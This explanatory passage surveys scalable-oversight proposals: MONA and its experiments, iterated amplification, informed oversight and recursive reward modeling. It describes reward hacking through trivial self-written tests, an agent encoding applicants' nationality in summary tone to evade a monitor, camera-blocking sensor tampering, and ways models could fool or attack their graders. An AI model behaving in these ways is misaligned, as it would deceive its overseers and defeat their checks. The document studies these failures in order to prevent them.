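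r(sₜ, aₜ) + E[γ r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ² r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …],

where r is the reward for a single step, E is the expectation over what happens next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Myopic training keeps only the first term,

r(sₜ, aₜ),

which is the same as setting γ to zero. By itself this would teach an agent little about tasks that pay off late, so MONA splits the reward for the present step into two parts:

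rᴵ(sₜ, aₜ) + rᴬ(sₜ, aₜ).

The first part, rᴵ, is the immediate reward from the task. The second, rᴬ, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. The overseer may ask the agent for its reasons or commission a whole research project before giving a score, but may not wait for the action's results and base the score on them.

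Farquhar and colleagues also drew diagrams of which variables influence which under each objective. They proved that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present state, reward and approval. A MONA agent therefore still gains from making the overseer think well of a bad action.

### A setup that only ordinary training reinforces

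Consider an agent that first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Its second reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes. The overseer can judge whether the tests are correct but is poor at judging whether they are thorough. Suppose the scores come out as follows, with γ = 1:

| First step | Approval of the tests | Reward for the program | First step's score, ordinary training | First step's score, myopic training |
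|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Trivial tests | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training reinforces writing trivial tests, because they make the second step easy, while myopic training reinforces writing thorough ones. The two objectives are identical at the second step, since no later reward exists, so an agent that already has trivial tests will learn to write a trivial program under either. But myopic training gives the agent no incentive to write trivial tests in the first place.

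This can work even if the overseer doesn't recognize the setup. If both sets of tests got 0.8, myopic training would not favor either, while ordinary training would still favor the trivial ones by 0.4. But if the trivial tests got 0.9, perhaps because simple tests are easier to get right, myopic training would reinforce them too.

### Experiments with language models

Farquhar and colleagues built this task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, to represent delegated oversight, in which people rely on an AI for part of its own evaluation. The agent wrote ten tests for each programming problem. A frozen copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for coverage. The agent then wrote code and got a reward for passing its own tests. Training used 649 problems and evaluation used 500. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers prompted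 it to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Both methods received the same scores and differed only in whether the reward for passing the tests also fed back into the test-writing step.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and its program returned the input unchanged. Later its programs mostly returned a constant. The MONA agent's program called Python's sorting function. The MONA agent received less training reward than the ordinary agent but did better on separate, good-quality tests, and this pattern held over ten runs of each method.

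The MONA agent seems to have kept the model's existing habit of writing reasonably varied tests because nothing in training discouraged it. This result does not show that approval taught the agent to write thorough tests, since the scoring deliberately excluded thoroughness. A model that started with worse habits might have needed better approval.

The second task concerned encoded reasoning, in which a model hides information in text that looks innocent. The agent summarized a loan application, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalized any reference to the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while cash flow indicated the correct decision only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that used only cash flow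 could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

MONA ended up at roughly that level. The ordinarily trained agent exceeded it, although the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale that ran to 1. To find out how, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, which sharply reduced the ordinary agent's performance but not the MONA agent's. The ordinary agent had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. In one pair of applications, a teacher earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. The summary for the Welsh version called this a very low debt-to-income ratio, while the one for the English version warned of very little disposable income.

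The monitor's penalty does not seem to fully explain why the agent learned to hide. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone instead. They suspect the model was already disinclined to mention nationality, which shaped what it tried during training. The agent had an incentive to pass the information along because it was rewarded for the final decision, and MONA removed that incentive.

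### Blocking the camera

A third experiment used a four-by-four grid to study longer sequences and sensor tampering. The agent earns 1 point for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, so the agent is meant to deliver only one, but it can deliver both if it first blocks the camera with a box.

The researchers varied how many steps ahead the training looked, from one to fifty. With accurate approval, looking one step ahead produced the intended behavior, while long horizons produced camera-blocking. When they added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance and no hacking. When they made the camera harder to block, so that it took two or three boxes, hacking appeared only at longer horizons. A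 developer who doesn't know how long the shortest exploit is can't use these results to determine a safe horizon.

The same contrast appeared with a neural network. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from DeepMind's released results. Ordinary training produced hacking in 91.5% of cases and intended behavior in 7.7%, while MONA produced no hacking and intended behavior in 99.9%. DeepMind's researchers also applied MONA to an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned the behavior, so MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the exploit.

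### The performance cost

In all three tasks, the reward lost under MONA was reward for cheating. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the more worrying drawback, the loss of good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder. An overseer who agreed would have given it low approval, and an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it.

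MONA can still produce an agent that outperforms its overseer. Suppose the approval for an action is the expected reward if a human expert took over right after it. The agent then picks the best action given that the expert will continue. By the policy improvement theorem, doing this at every step performs at least as well as the expert. If the approval instead assumes that an optimal agent will continue, MONA produces an optimal agent. Both results assume that the approval is exact.

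In 2025 the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems in use at the time, because reward hacking was doing limited harm and developers could still find and patch it. Ordinary chatbot training, in which people rate one reply at a time, is also already close to myopic. MONA would make more difference when training agents for long tasks.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

An overseer who can't tell whether a step is good might want to try it out. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen model make a decision from each summary, and they used the result in place of approval for the summary. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen model toward the decision that nationality predicted. Myopic training had removed the agent's incentive to coordinate with its own later steps, but it could still coordinate with the frozen model.

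Approval is safest when the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task, but this restricts the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that the overseer should often instead predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next. Letting someone more capable make the prediction is riskier. Traders in a prediction market might spot the hidden cues in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why. Giving a grader better forecasters can therefore bring the exploit back, unless the forecasters also report what they noticed.

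Developers of reasoning models often score individual steps using final outcomes, which MONA rules out. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists methods that do this, such as PRIME for mathematics and code, and others that combine step scores with final outcomes, such as Reward-SQL for database queries. Feedback on each step does not make training safe in MONA's sense if it is derived from outcomes.

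### Learned approval

In the camera task, DeepMind derived approval from a policy that already behaved perfectly, which a real overseer would not have. Heath tested what happens when a model has to learn the approval. He trained two simple classifiers on sampled moves, one to predict whether a move belonged to intended behavior and the other whether it belonged to hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the reward.

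The best version never hacked, but it performed the intended behavior only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations had only one run. An agent that mostly fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat, as Heath points out, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence for learned approval. Longer training could have brought back either competence or hacking.

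One of the classifiers also learned from examples of hacking, so the design assumes that somebody can identify hacking, which MONA isn't supposed to require. A harder test would train the approval on the judgments of an overseer who doesn't know about the camera trick.

### Fooling the overseer in one step

MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking. In the programming task, the agent could use the second step to write a program that checks for each test input and returns the expected answer. This needs no preparation in an earlier step, so myopic training can reinforce it. A small penalty for long programs discouraged it in the experiment. Myopic training can also reinforce flattery, because a reply that tells users what they want to hear gets its rating immediately.

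Evaluation-child's blackboard trick also takes one step and no preparation, and MONA doesn't limit the search that finds it. Letting the agent explain its action to the overseer before getting approval gives it more ways to mislead. Farquhar and colleagues allow such explanations but warn that they can make single-step hacking more likely.

The researchers argue for accepting this on practical grounds. With only a single step, the agent has fewer options and can't first lead the overseer into unfamiliar situations or undermine the evaluation of later steps. Designers can also limit how much harm one step can do, and they should make steps small enough to judge accurately and well below the size at which a single step could be dangerous. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how small that is for a strongly superhuman system.

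One reader asked Shah whether an agent trained this way to use a computer would end up taking actions that looked good to its judges but accomplished nothing. Shah replied that, when booking a restaurant, the overseer might carelessly approve a click on "Menu" but would then approve going back and clicking on "Book", so the agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. He assumed a fairly weak agent and an overseer who makes ordinary mistakes. The next click would not correct an agent that understood the overseer well enough to look for actions the overseer misjudges.

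### Ngo's case against myopic training

In 2020, before MONA, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training makes supervision much harder without a clear gain in safety. A myopic overseer has to know in advance which actions are good, while an ordinary overseer only has to recognize a good result and let training work out which actions led to it. AlphaGo's designers, for example, could reward it for winning, and Ngo thought that having to understand the merits of every move first would have set the program back by years or decades.

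He also argued that the two kinds of training are less different than they look. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s. One can always write down an ordinary reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ ranges over the actions available there. An agent that maximizes the long-run sum of R values each action at R plus γ times the value of the best next action. Substituting M for that value makes the last two terms cancel and leaves M(s, a), so the long-sighted agent ranks actions exactly as the approval does. If planning far ahead helps an agent score well on one, it helps on the other.

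Turner, who defended myopic training at the time, replied that this argument, taken on its own, proves too much. Even an agent that acts at random maximizes some reward function, and nobody would conclude that it seeks power. The approval functions that people would actually produce are what matter, and Shah's main argument was about these. He thought that small errors in a reward can make catastrophic behavior optimal, while small errors in approval probably can't, since people would disapprove of the steps toward a catastrophe. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game went in circles because this scored points. A person judging each action would not have approved. Ngo answered that a person watching closely could have corrected the ordinary reward as well.

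Ngo's most direct challenge to the safety claim is a thought experiment about an AI that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time. The finished novel would contain propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor predicts the paragraphs that will follow and is swayed by the propaganda in that prediction. The supervisor then approves the first paragraph a little more, which reinforces the plan to manipulate. A vaguer prediction would avoid this, but Ngo doubted that it could guide complicated work such as building a rocket, because a supervisor who can't foresee which nuts and bolts the rocket will need can't approve of making them.

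DeepMind's loan experiments support part of this. The exploit returned when the approval came from playing the task forward, much as Ngo's example would suggest, but not when the approval came from a rater who read only the summary. That rater had an easy job, though, because the task had two steps and the second supplied its own reward, so the agent could do well without much foresight from anyone. None of the three experiments tested whether approval can guide a long project that the overseer only partly understands, which is where Ngo expected the method to fail.

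Shah changed his position on one point. In 2020 he answered the worry about lost performance by saying that an overseer could watch the whole sequence and then approve or disapprove of each action. Ngo objected that if the early actions mislead the overseer about the final state, the overseer will approve of all of them, just as ordinary training would reinforce them. Under MONA, the overseer cannot use this kind of hindsight. Shah and Ngo also came to agree, broadly, that they differed over whether people can judge an action other than by estimating its consequences. Both were mainly thinking of an overseer more capable than the agent, which Shah expected amplification and debate to provide.

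### Myopic training and myopic goals

Even Shah accepted Ngo's point that myopic training need not produce an agent with myopic goals. Training is myopic because of how rewards affect learning, and the trained agent may still care about long-term outcomes. MONA's theorem concerns the incentives that the training objective creates, but it doesn't establish that a trained network will have those incentives and no others.

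An agent could do well under MONA by caring only about the approval for its present action, which would make it a grader-optimizer with a very short horizon. It could also do well by caring about the distant results the overseer had in mind, since choosing actions for those results would earn approval too. That agent might not want to deceive the overseer for its own sake, but it could plan over many steps, and if its idea of a good result were slightly wrong, it might deceive the overseer to achieve that result.

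Farquhar and colleagues say that their method, MONA, removes an incentive but does not guarantee how a model will behave. A model that has acquired a character through other training may pursue exploits that MONA never rewarded. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith argues that short training episodes can still make long-term goals more likely if developers use them to induce long-term optimization. Non-myopic approval has much the same purpose, so the better the overseer is at rewarding useful preparation for the future, the less one can infer from the short horizon about how far ahead the agent will plan.

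## Iterated amplification

MONA's approval can only be as good as the overseer who gives it, and Shah expected amplification or debate to provide an overseer more capable than the agent. Christiano proposed iterated amplification as a way to build such an overseer. It alternates between two steps. In amplification, a person answers a question with the help of several copies of an AI assistant. In distillation, developers train a new assistant to do alone what the person and the copies did together. Copies of the new assistant then replace the old ones, and the cycle repeats.

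Whether the grader-optimizer critique applies depends on how the developers do distillation. They can train the new assistant to copy the overseer's answers, or reward it for answers the overseer rates highly.

### The loop on a shuffled deck

Suppose a machine shuffles 64 cards in exactly the same way every time, and a chart shows where one shuffle sends each position. Someone wants to know where the card in position 5 will be after 13 shuffles. Write σ(x) for the position that a card in position x moves to in one shuffle. A long question then splits into shorter ones:

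σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))).

To find where position 5 ends up after 13 shuffles, the person asks one copy of the assistant where it ends up after 6. If the answer is 40, the person asks another copy where position 40 ends up after 6 more, then looks up the last shuffle on the chart.

At first the assistant answers randomly, so the person, using the chart, can handle only two or three shuffles. The developers train the assistant on those answers. With copies of the trained assistant, the person can handle 4 to 7 shuffles, then 8 to 15 in the next round, then 16 to 31, then 32 to 63. After five rounds the assistant can answer a question about 63 shuffles by itself, although the person only ever halved questions and read the chart.

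Errors accumulate from one assistant to the next. If the first assistant is wrong 1% of the time, errors are independent, and training neither adds nor removes any, the fifth is wrong about 15% of the time. This is because each of the fifth assistant's answers depends on 16 answers from the first.

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) ran this loop on five toy problems, including repeated permutations like the shuffles and finding the shortest path through a network. The assistant learned all five almost as fast as a model trained directly on correct answers, though with about twice the computation per question. Direct training took tens of millions of correct answers, while the loop needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question and combine the results.

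The experiment showed that the loop can be stable without an outside measure of success. It did not test whether people can split up messy real questions, because a hand-coded algorithm took the person's place. It also did not test whether the assistant would learn to fool its overseer, because the assistant was only learning to predict the overseer's answers. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward function from the amplified system and training the assistant to maximize it. Turner's critique concerns this arrangement.

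AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, had already succeeded with a similar loop, in which a search improves on a network's moves and the network then learns from the search. In those games, however, the rules determine who won, and iterated amplification has no comparable objective check. *EnsemW2S* (2024) combines several weak language models, token by token, to supervise a stronger one. This resembles one round of iterated amplification, except that the weak models first learn from labeled data and no person coordinates them.

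### Copying the overseer or pleasing it

Suppose the person and the helpers conclude that the card ends up in position 31. An assistant trained by imitation gets full credit for answering 31 and less for anything else, however well it argues. One trained on approval might answer 12 and add a neat but faulty derivation. If the overseer finds the derivation convincing and rates it highly, training reinforces writing such derivations.

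Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger compared imitative and approval-based amplification in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He writes Amp(M) for a human answering questions with access to a model M. Imitative amplification repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M), and approval-based amplification trains M to maximize Amp(M)'s approval. With unlimited data, training and model size, imitation converges on what Christiano calls HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an enormous tree of people who consult one another, so the designers need to worry about what those people would do.

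Training for approval produces a different tree, with models between the people. Each model is trained to win approval from a different part of the tree, so a safety argument has to cover all of them. Hubinger warned that this training "directly incentivizes M to fool H into approving of it", where M is the model and H is the human. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research organization FAR AI similarly rated the incentive to exploit a helper model as low for imitation learning and high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model.

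Turner's criticism is narrower than Hubinger's warning. It applies only to designs that intend the agent to be "terminally motivated by the amplified overseer's ratings", that is, to want them for their own sake. It therefore does not apply to imitation, or to approval-based training whose designers hope to produce an agent that cares about correct answers. Such an agent might still learn bad habits from its overseer's mistaken ratings, which is the danger Hubinger had in mind, but it would not look for more mistakes to exploit.

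Approval-based training remains tempting because people can often recognize a good idea that they could not have produced, so the model might find arguments that would never occur to anyone in the HCH tree. It might also find arguments that only sound good, and if their flaws take years to show, the training will seem to work better than it does. Hubinger mentions a compromise in which the human rates an answer by how close it is to what the human would have said before seeing it. This recovers HCH in the limit but gives up most of the benefit of rating answers the human could not have thought of.

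Imitation doesn't entirely remove the search for high scores. Christiano pointed out that it is a good algorithm to search through many actions for the one with the highest evaluation, and that a capable system will need to use it after training too. If the amplified overseer answers a question by running such a search, a faithful imitator will reproduce whatever the search returns, including an action that exploits an error in the evaluation. Christiano therefore thought that developers would have to fix the overseer's vulnerabilities whichever distillation method they used.

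### Keeping the overseer ahead

The main defense of approval-based amplification is that the overseer should always be more capable than the model it judges. In each round, a person uses several copies of the current assistant to rate a single new model. Christiano wanted to preserve alignment at each small step, so that the most capable aligned system would stay close in capability to the one in training.

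Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the 2018 experiment, guessed that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would answer that nobody has a safe way to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 199, even though it would be very useful for building one with an IQ of 200. A learning process powerful enough to produce any aligned AI, even a dim one, might already be powerful enough to produce an AI with aims of its own.

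Small steps can also add up to a large risk. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) analyzes a chain in which each system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. It measures strength on the Elo scale from chess, where a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about 91%. In its numerical examples, the chain succeeds less than 52% of the time when the final system is 400 points stronger than the original overseer, and less often when the gap is larger. These figures come from a model of oversight, and amplification would give each overseer extra helpers, but the figures still give reason to doubt that short steps make a chain safe.

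Turner's objection would apply even if the overseer remained more capable than the agent, because he thinks judging a plan stops being easier than making one once the planner tries to compromise the judge. In one of his examples, amplified humans spend 5,000 years considering how many diamonds a plan would produce. Turner expects that some long sequence of actions would impair all of them and make them stop early and report a huge number, in which case adding more humans or more time would not help.

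Shah replied that Turner was picturing a grader that sees only finished plans. If a plan says to synthesize a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond, such a grader may be unable to tell what the DNA is for. A competent grader would also see all the reasoning that led to the plan, and perhaps the model's whole training history. It would reject a plan to make the AI much smarter without also improving the grader, and would favor work on making the grader wiser. Shah did not want developers to set out to build a grader-optimizer, but he thought one aimed at such a competent grader could be acceptable.

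This answers Turner's example as long as the agent's reasoning reveals the attack. If a model thinks "this derivation will confuse the overseer", a grader that can read the thought can catch it. Wei Dai described a case in which no such thought exists. The agent is thinking about an unrelated topic, and that line of thought happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgment. The agent thinks this way because training tried many variations and kept those that scored well. The search for the flaw happened during training, so the agent's reasoning contains no hostile intention for the overseer to find. Dai's agent need not be a grader-optimizer, since it may not want a high score.

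Hubinger agreed that the concern was real. He expected training to change a model slowly and continuously, so that an amplified version of an earlier model could inspect the later ones, spot a developing attack and retrain from just before it began. If the overseer was merely unsure about a model, developers could retrain it to be more transparent. Dai replied that training might have far more computing power than the model and eventually find every available attack, and that future training methods might not change models slowly and continuously. When he asked what inspecting for attacks would involve, Hubinger said that this was the hard part and still a very open question.

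### Informed oversight

Shah's reply assumes a solution to what Christiano calls informed oversight, the problem of working out everything the agent knows about how good its proposed action is. An overseer can't do this just by seeing everything the agent sees. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent defends a computer system from attackers. An overseer who watches the bits crossing an interface learns almost nothing from them, and a harmless-looking sequence can cause a lot of trouble.

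A reader suggested giving a low rating to any action the overseer doesn't understand. This would make the agent less useful at first, but a later round of amplification could restore its abilities. Christiano answered that some actions reliably work for reasons that are very hard to discover. By the time the overseer could understand them, the agent would be taking actions that are even harder to understand. He also doubted that anyone could divide actions into those they understand and those they don't, since every action has some unforeseen consequences.

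The reader then asked why the overseer couldn't judge an action as if it were the overseer's own idea. Christiano replied that people who work out a sophisticated plan themselves usually know why it works, unless they were lucky or found it with a very powerful search. But an agent may have chosen its plan for a consequence that the overseer doesn't know about.

Letting the overseer read the agent's thoughts could close this gap, and an amplified overseer has more computing power for this. But *informed oversight*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, points out that the overseer would need to understand something about how the agent's mind is built. Christiano suggested training a model that shares weights with the agent to explain the agent's thinking. Its explanations would also need checking, because rewarding explanations that sound right encourages the model to give them even when they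 are wrong.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu later studied the problem in a simpler setting in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). A model predicts what cameras will show, and a planner looks for actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of these actions tamper with the cameras, so the footage shows happy people whatever is happening. The model may "know" about the tampering, in the sense that its predictions depend on it, and the difficulty is getting the model to report it.

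Imitation doesn't remove the need for informed oversight. Christiano said that developers who distill by imitation wouldn't need it to specify what the model should do, since the model only has to match the overseer. They would still need it to check whether training had produced a capable model with aims of its own that imitates only when this serves those aims. Shah made a similar point about Turner's alternative, saying that a finished value-executor wouldn't need an informed grader, but that developers would need one during training to avoid rewarding the wrong behavior by mistake.

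### Showing each person only small pieces

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano considers an overseer who not only lacks knowledge but can also be turned against the project by something he reads. If, one day in a million, Christiano had an irresistible urge to watch the world burn, a large enough group of copies of him could outvote the copy that had it. But if a clever argument persuaded one copy to sabotage the group, it would persuade the others too. He calls such an input an attack, and he calls the problem of making a group harder to attack than any of its members security amplification.

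He proposes to keep anyone from reading a dangerous message in full. The group splits each question into pieces, and members pass information to one another without looking at it. To find out whether some event helped cause the Great Depression, the group might ask one member only when [a] happened, where [a] stands for the event.

To make this precise, Christiano imagines a person writing questions at random, using any strategy that isn't actively malicious. If question Q comes up with probability μ(Q), its complexity is

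k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

so common questions are simple and very unusual ones are complex. The plan works if the simplest possible attack is more complex than the questions that the group can't split any further. Any input complex enough to contain an attack then gets broken into pieces too simple to contain one. Building groups out of groups repeats the gain.

The pieces should usually be simpler because many different questions lead to the same piece. Suppose that half the time the imagined writer picks a random question and then one of the N subquestions that come up in answering it. For a subquestion Q′ that can arise from questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on,

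μ(Q′) > [μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …] / 2N.

Q′ is therefore simpler than its parent question if the parent accounts for at most 1/(2N) of the sum in brackets. With 16 subquestions this limit is 1/32, so each subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about its parent. Christiano was sure this was not the right definition of complexity, so the calculation mainly shows what a proper argument would have to establish.

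He felt fairly safe assuming that a careful, well-briefed overseer could face 10⁸ random questions without meeting an attack, but fairly unsafe assuming the same for 10³⁰. The lower figure could feasibly be tested directly. He estimated that ten people writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year, and that deliberately looking for attacks might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* converts the two figures into roughly 10 and 38 words of typical English, or 6 and 24 pixels of a greyscale image.

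An overseer who reads ten words at a time faces far fewer possible inputs than the 10⁹⁰⁰ possible 300-word actions considered earlier, so it has far fewer chances to be fooled. This protects the grader in much the same way that a small set of actions does under Turner's exception for approval-directed agents. It protects the individual readers, but the group as a whole might still reach a wrong verdict.

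Limiting people to short questions also takes away some of the group's abilities. Dai gave the example of a person who has learned French from many examples and can translate a sentence, but can't break that skill into ten-word questions. Christiano accepted that translations would get worse, and that after enough rounds the system might not know French and would have to look words up in a dictionary. He didn't know whether overseers this limited could still be combined into arbitrarily capable groups. Hubinger doubted that this approach could compete with other systems and preferred to filter out strange inputs.

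Dai also worried about mistakes in the splitting, which he compared to writing a program. One of Christiano's own examples shows how this could bring the problem back. A group asks "What does the user want?", gets a description of the user's values, and then asks which behavior is best according to those values. Each question is harmless on its own, but together they start a search for whatever scores highest on an imperfect description. Christiano concluded that being sensible would not be enough, and that the people in the system would need to know which kinds of optimization are dangerous.

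### Yudkowsky's objections

In 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a long critique of the scheme, and Christiano added replies. Yudkowsky did not see why a system made of aligned parts should be aligned. He argued that if good people operate the parts of a computer and none of them understands the program, their goodness has no effect on what the program does. Christiano had described people who work for a single day and pass messages without seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows rules for manipulating Chinese text that he can't read.

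Yudkowsky's test case was a group of people who know arithmetic and have one day each, which is long enough to learn algebra. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that relies on advanced calculus and has no everyday metaphor. If they succeeded by blindly carrying out the steps of some larger intelligence, none of them could tell whether that intelligence was using the method for good or evil.

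Christiano replied that he was not relying on the principle that aligned parts make an aligned whole. In his view, misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimization. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no dangerous optimization, combine them in ways that introduce none, and repeat. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how far intellectual work can be divided up, and that experiments could help settle this.

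The bureaucracy objection reveals a conflict between two defenses of amplification. Shah's grader is safe because it follows the agent's whole line of reasoning, but security amplification protects people by ensuring that none of them follows all of it. One system can have both properties only if the group understands things that no member understands, and Yudkowsky doubted that the members' good intentions would carry over to such a group.

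Yudkowsky made the same argument about approval that Turner would later make. He expected that if developers trained a system to make a group of people with an IQ of 90 report high approval, and the system was much smarter than the group, it would hack those people. Christiano agreed that aligned people can end up carrying out unaligned optimization, and that amplification works only if it can improve capability without causing this.

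Yudkowsky was more excited about imitation. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original, and there would be no approval signal to exploit. But he thought exact imitation was harder than outdoing the person. For example, a program that plays Go exactly like the nineteenth-century master Shusaku is harder to build than one that beats him. An AI able to imitate people that closely would already be dangerous, and developers would have to trust it to do the imitating.

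He also didn't think that approximate imitation would keep the guarantee. He compared it to asking for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check that the program solves the cube, but it is much harder to check that it doesn't also use the computer's memory to send out phone signals. An imitation good enough to pass for human under human inspection could still have any flaw that people can't detect.

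Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his approach did not depend on it. He was counting on informed oversight to reveal an action's hidden side effects, and on separate methods to find situations where a model would behave badly. He wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

A later commenter thought progress in language modeling had made Yudkowsky's doubts about imitating people look much weaker than they did in 2018. That progress makes imitation a more practical way to distill, at least while the overseer's answers resemble things people have written. In later rounds, however, the model has to imitate an amplified group whose answers no single person could have produced. Finding out what a near-perfect copy has left out or added then requires informed oversight again.

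## Recursive reward modeling

Recursive reward modeling, like iterated amplification, uses today's assistants to help people oversee the next system, but it trains each new system by reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). Turner didn't include it in either of his lists, but it fits his description of an actor and a grader more literally than the schemes he named.

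The basic step is ordinary training with a reward model that learns from a user's judgments. Leike and colleagues assume that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They concede that the second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, but think it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation.

Unlike MONA's overseer, the user judges outcomes rather than single steps. Leike and colleagues agree with Ngo on this. The drawback is that the agent can also learn exploits that take many steps to set up.

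### A novel and its reviewers

Some outcomes are too long, too technical or too slow to unfold for a user to judge alone. For these, the user trains a series of agents. The user judges the work of the first agent, A₁, unaided. Each agent Aₖ₋₁ then helps the user judge the work of the next agent, Aₖ.

Leike and colleagues use the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading and assessing a whole novel for every training signal would take a lot of time, so an assistant reports on separate aspects of the book.

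| Level | Actor | What it produces | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant, A₁ | Plot summaries, grammar checks, notes on the characters and the prose | A reward model trained on the user's judgments of these reports |
| 2 | The author, A₂ | A novel | A reward model trained on the user's judgments of novels, made with A₁'s reports |

Each report is easier to write than a novel because it is shorter and covers only one aspect. But a user can't properly check a plot summary without knowing the plot. So whoever trains A₁ must either read much of the novel or add a lower level of agents that summarize single chapters.

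The reports also have to cover everything that matters. If none of them covers whether the ending makes sense, A₂ can write a nonsensical ending without losing reward. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose a list of things to check and another could point out what it omits. Choosing the criteria would then be another graded task.

### Graders at every level

Unlike an approval-directed agent, which predicts a person's rating, or an assistant trained by imitation, which needs no rating, an agent in recursive reward modeling is trained to raise a score computed by a separate network, the reward model. The reward model learns from a user who relies on assistants, and those assistants were trained with other reward models. A bad novel can therefore get a high score because the reward model mispredicts the user, because the user misjudges the novel, or because A₁'s reports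 are wrong.

Suppose users tend to prefer plot summaries that read smoothly. Training then teaches A₁ to smooth over plot holes, so A₂ loses no reward for leaving them in. Neither agent has to intend to deceive, and A₁ gains nothing from A₂'s score. Leike and colleagues add that training the agents together, perhaps as copies of one model, may make more sense in practice. Copies would probably overlook many of the same flaws.

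None of this establishes that A₂ wants a high score, though Leike and colleagues often write as if A₂ would want one. They count it as an advantage that anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimizing for. If training works as they describe, A₂ is a grader-optimizer by design and the critique applies fully. They also list the "reward-result gap" as a problem to solve. This is the difference between the reward model and the reward function that the agent's behavior appears to follow. Turner would welcome one version of this gap, in which the agent came to care about good novels instead of the reward model's output.

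### Whether errors grow from level to level

Leike and colleagues leave open whether an assistant's mistakes cause larger ones in the next agent. If developers can keep errors bounded, they say, one could argue by induction that the whole series is aligned, because the first agent is aligned and each aligned agent helps produce an aligned successor. The argument also assumes that reward modeling produces aligned agents when the judgments are good, which is a claim about what training instills as well as about accuracy.

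A simple model shows what decides the matter. Let eₖ be the chance that the user's judgment at level k is wrong, and suppose that

eₖ = a + b eₖ₋₁,

where a is the chance of a new mistake and b measures how strongly mistakes in the assistance carry over. Let a be 1%, starting with e₁ = a. If b is 0.5, the error rate never exceeds 2%, however many levels there are. If b is 1.5, it reaches about 13% at the fifth level and keeps growing. A value of 1.5 is not extreme. It describes a user who relies on three reports and whom an error in any one of them misleads half the time.

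Errors therefore stay small only if the user or another assistant catches most of them. Leike and colleagues suggest using several agents at once, or training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. Using several agents helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. In the model, mistakes are also accidental, but reinforcement learning favors whatever scores well, including novels that happen to mislead the assisted user, so training can raise b.

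Leike and colleagues also borrow an analogy from complexity theory, which shows how reliable the assistant would have to be. A user working alone can handle problems of the form ∃x φ(x), where the agent offers a solution x and the user checks whether it passes a test φ. With an assistant, the user can handle ∃x ∀y φ(x, y). The agent offers x, the assistant responds with an objection y, and the user decides whether x survives it. A solution is correct only if it survives every possible y, so the assistant has to find a fatal objection whenever one exists, or the user will accept a bad solution.

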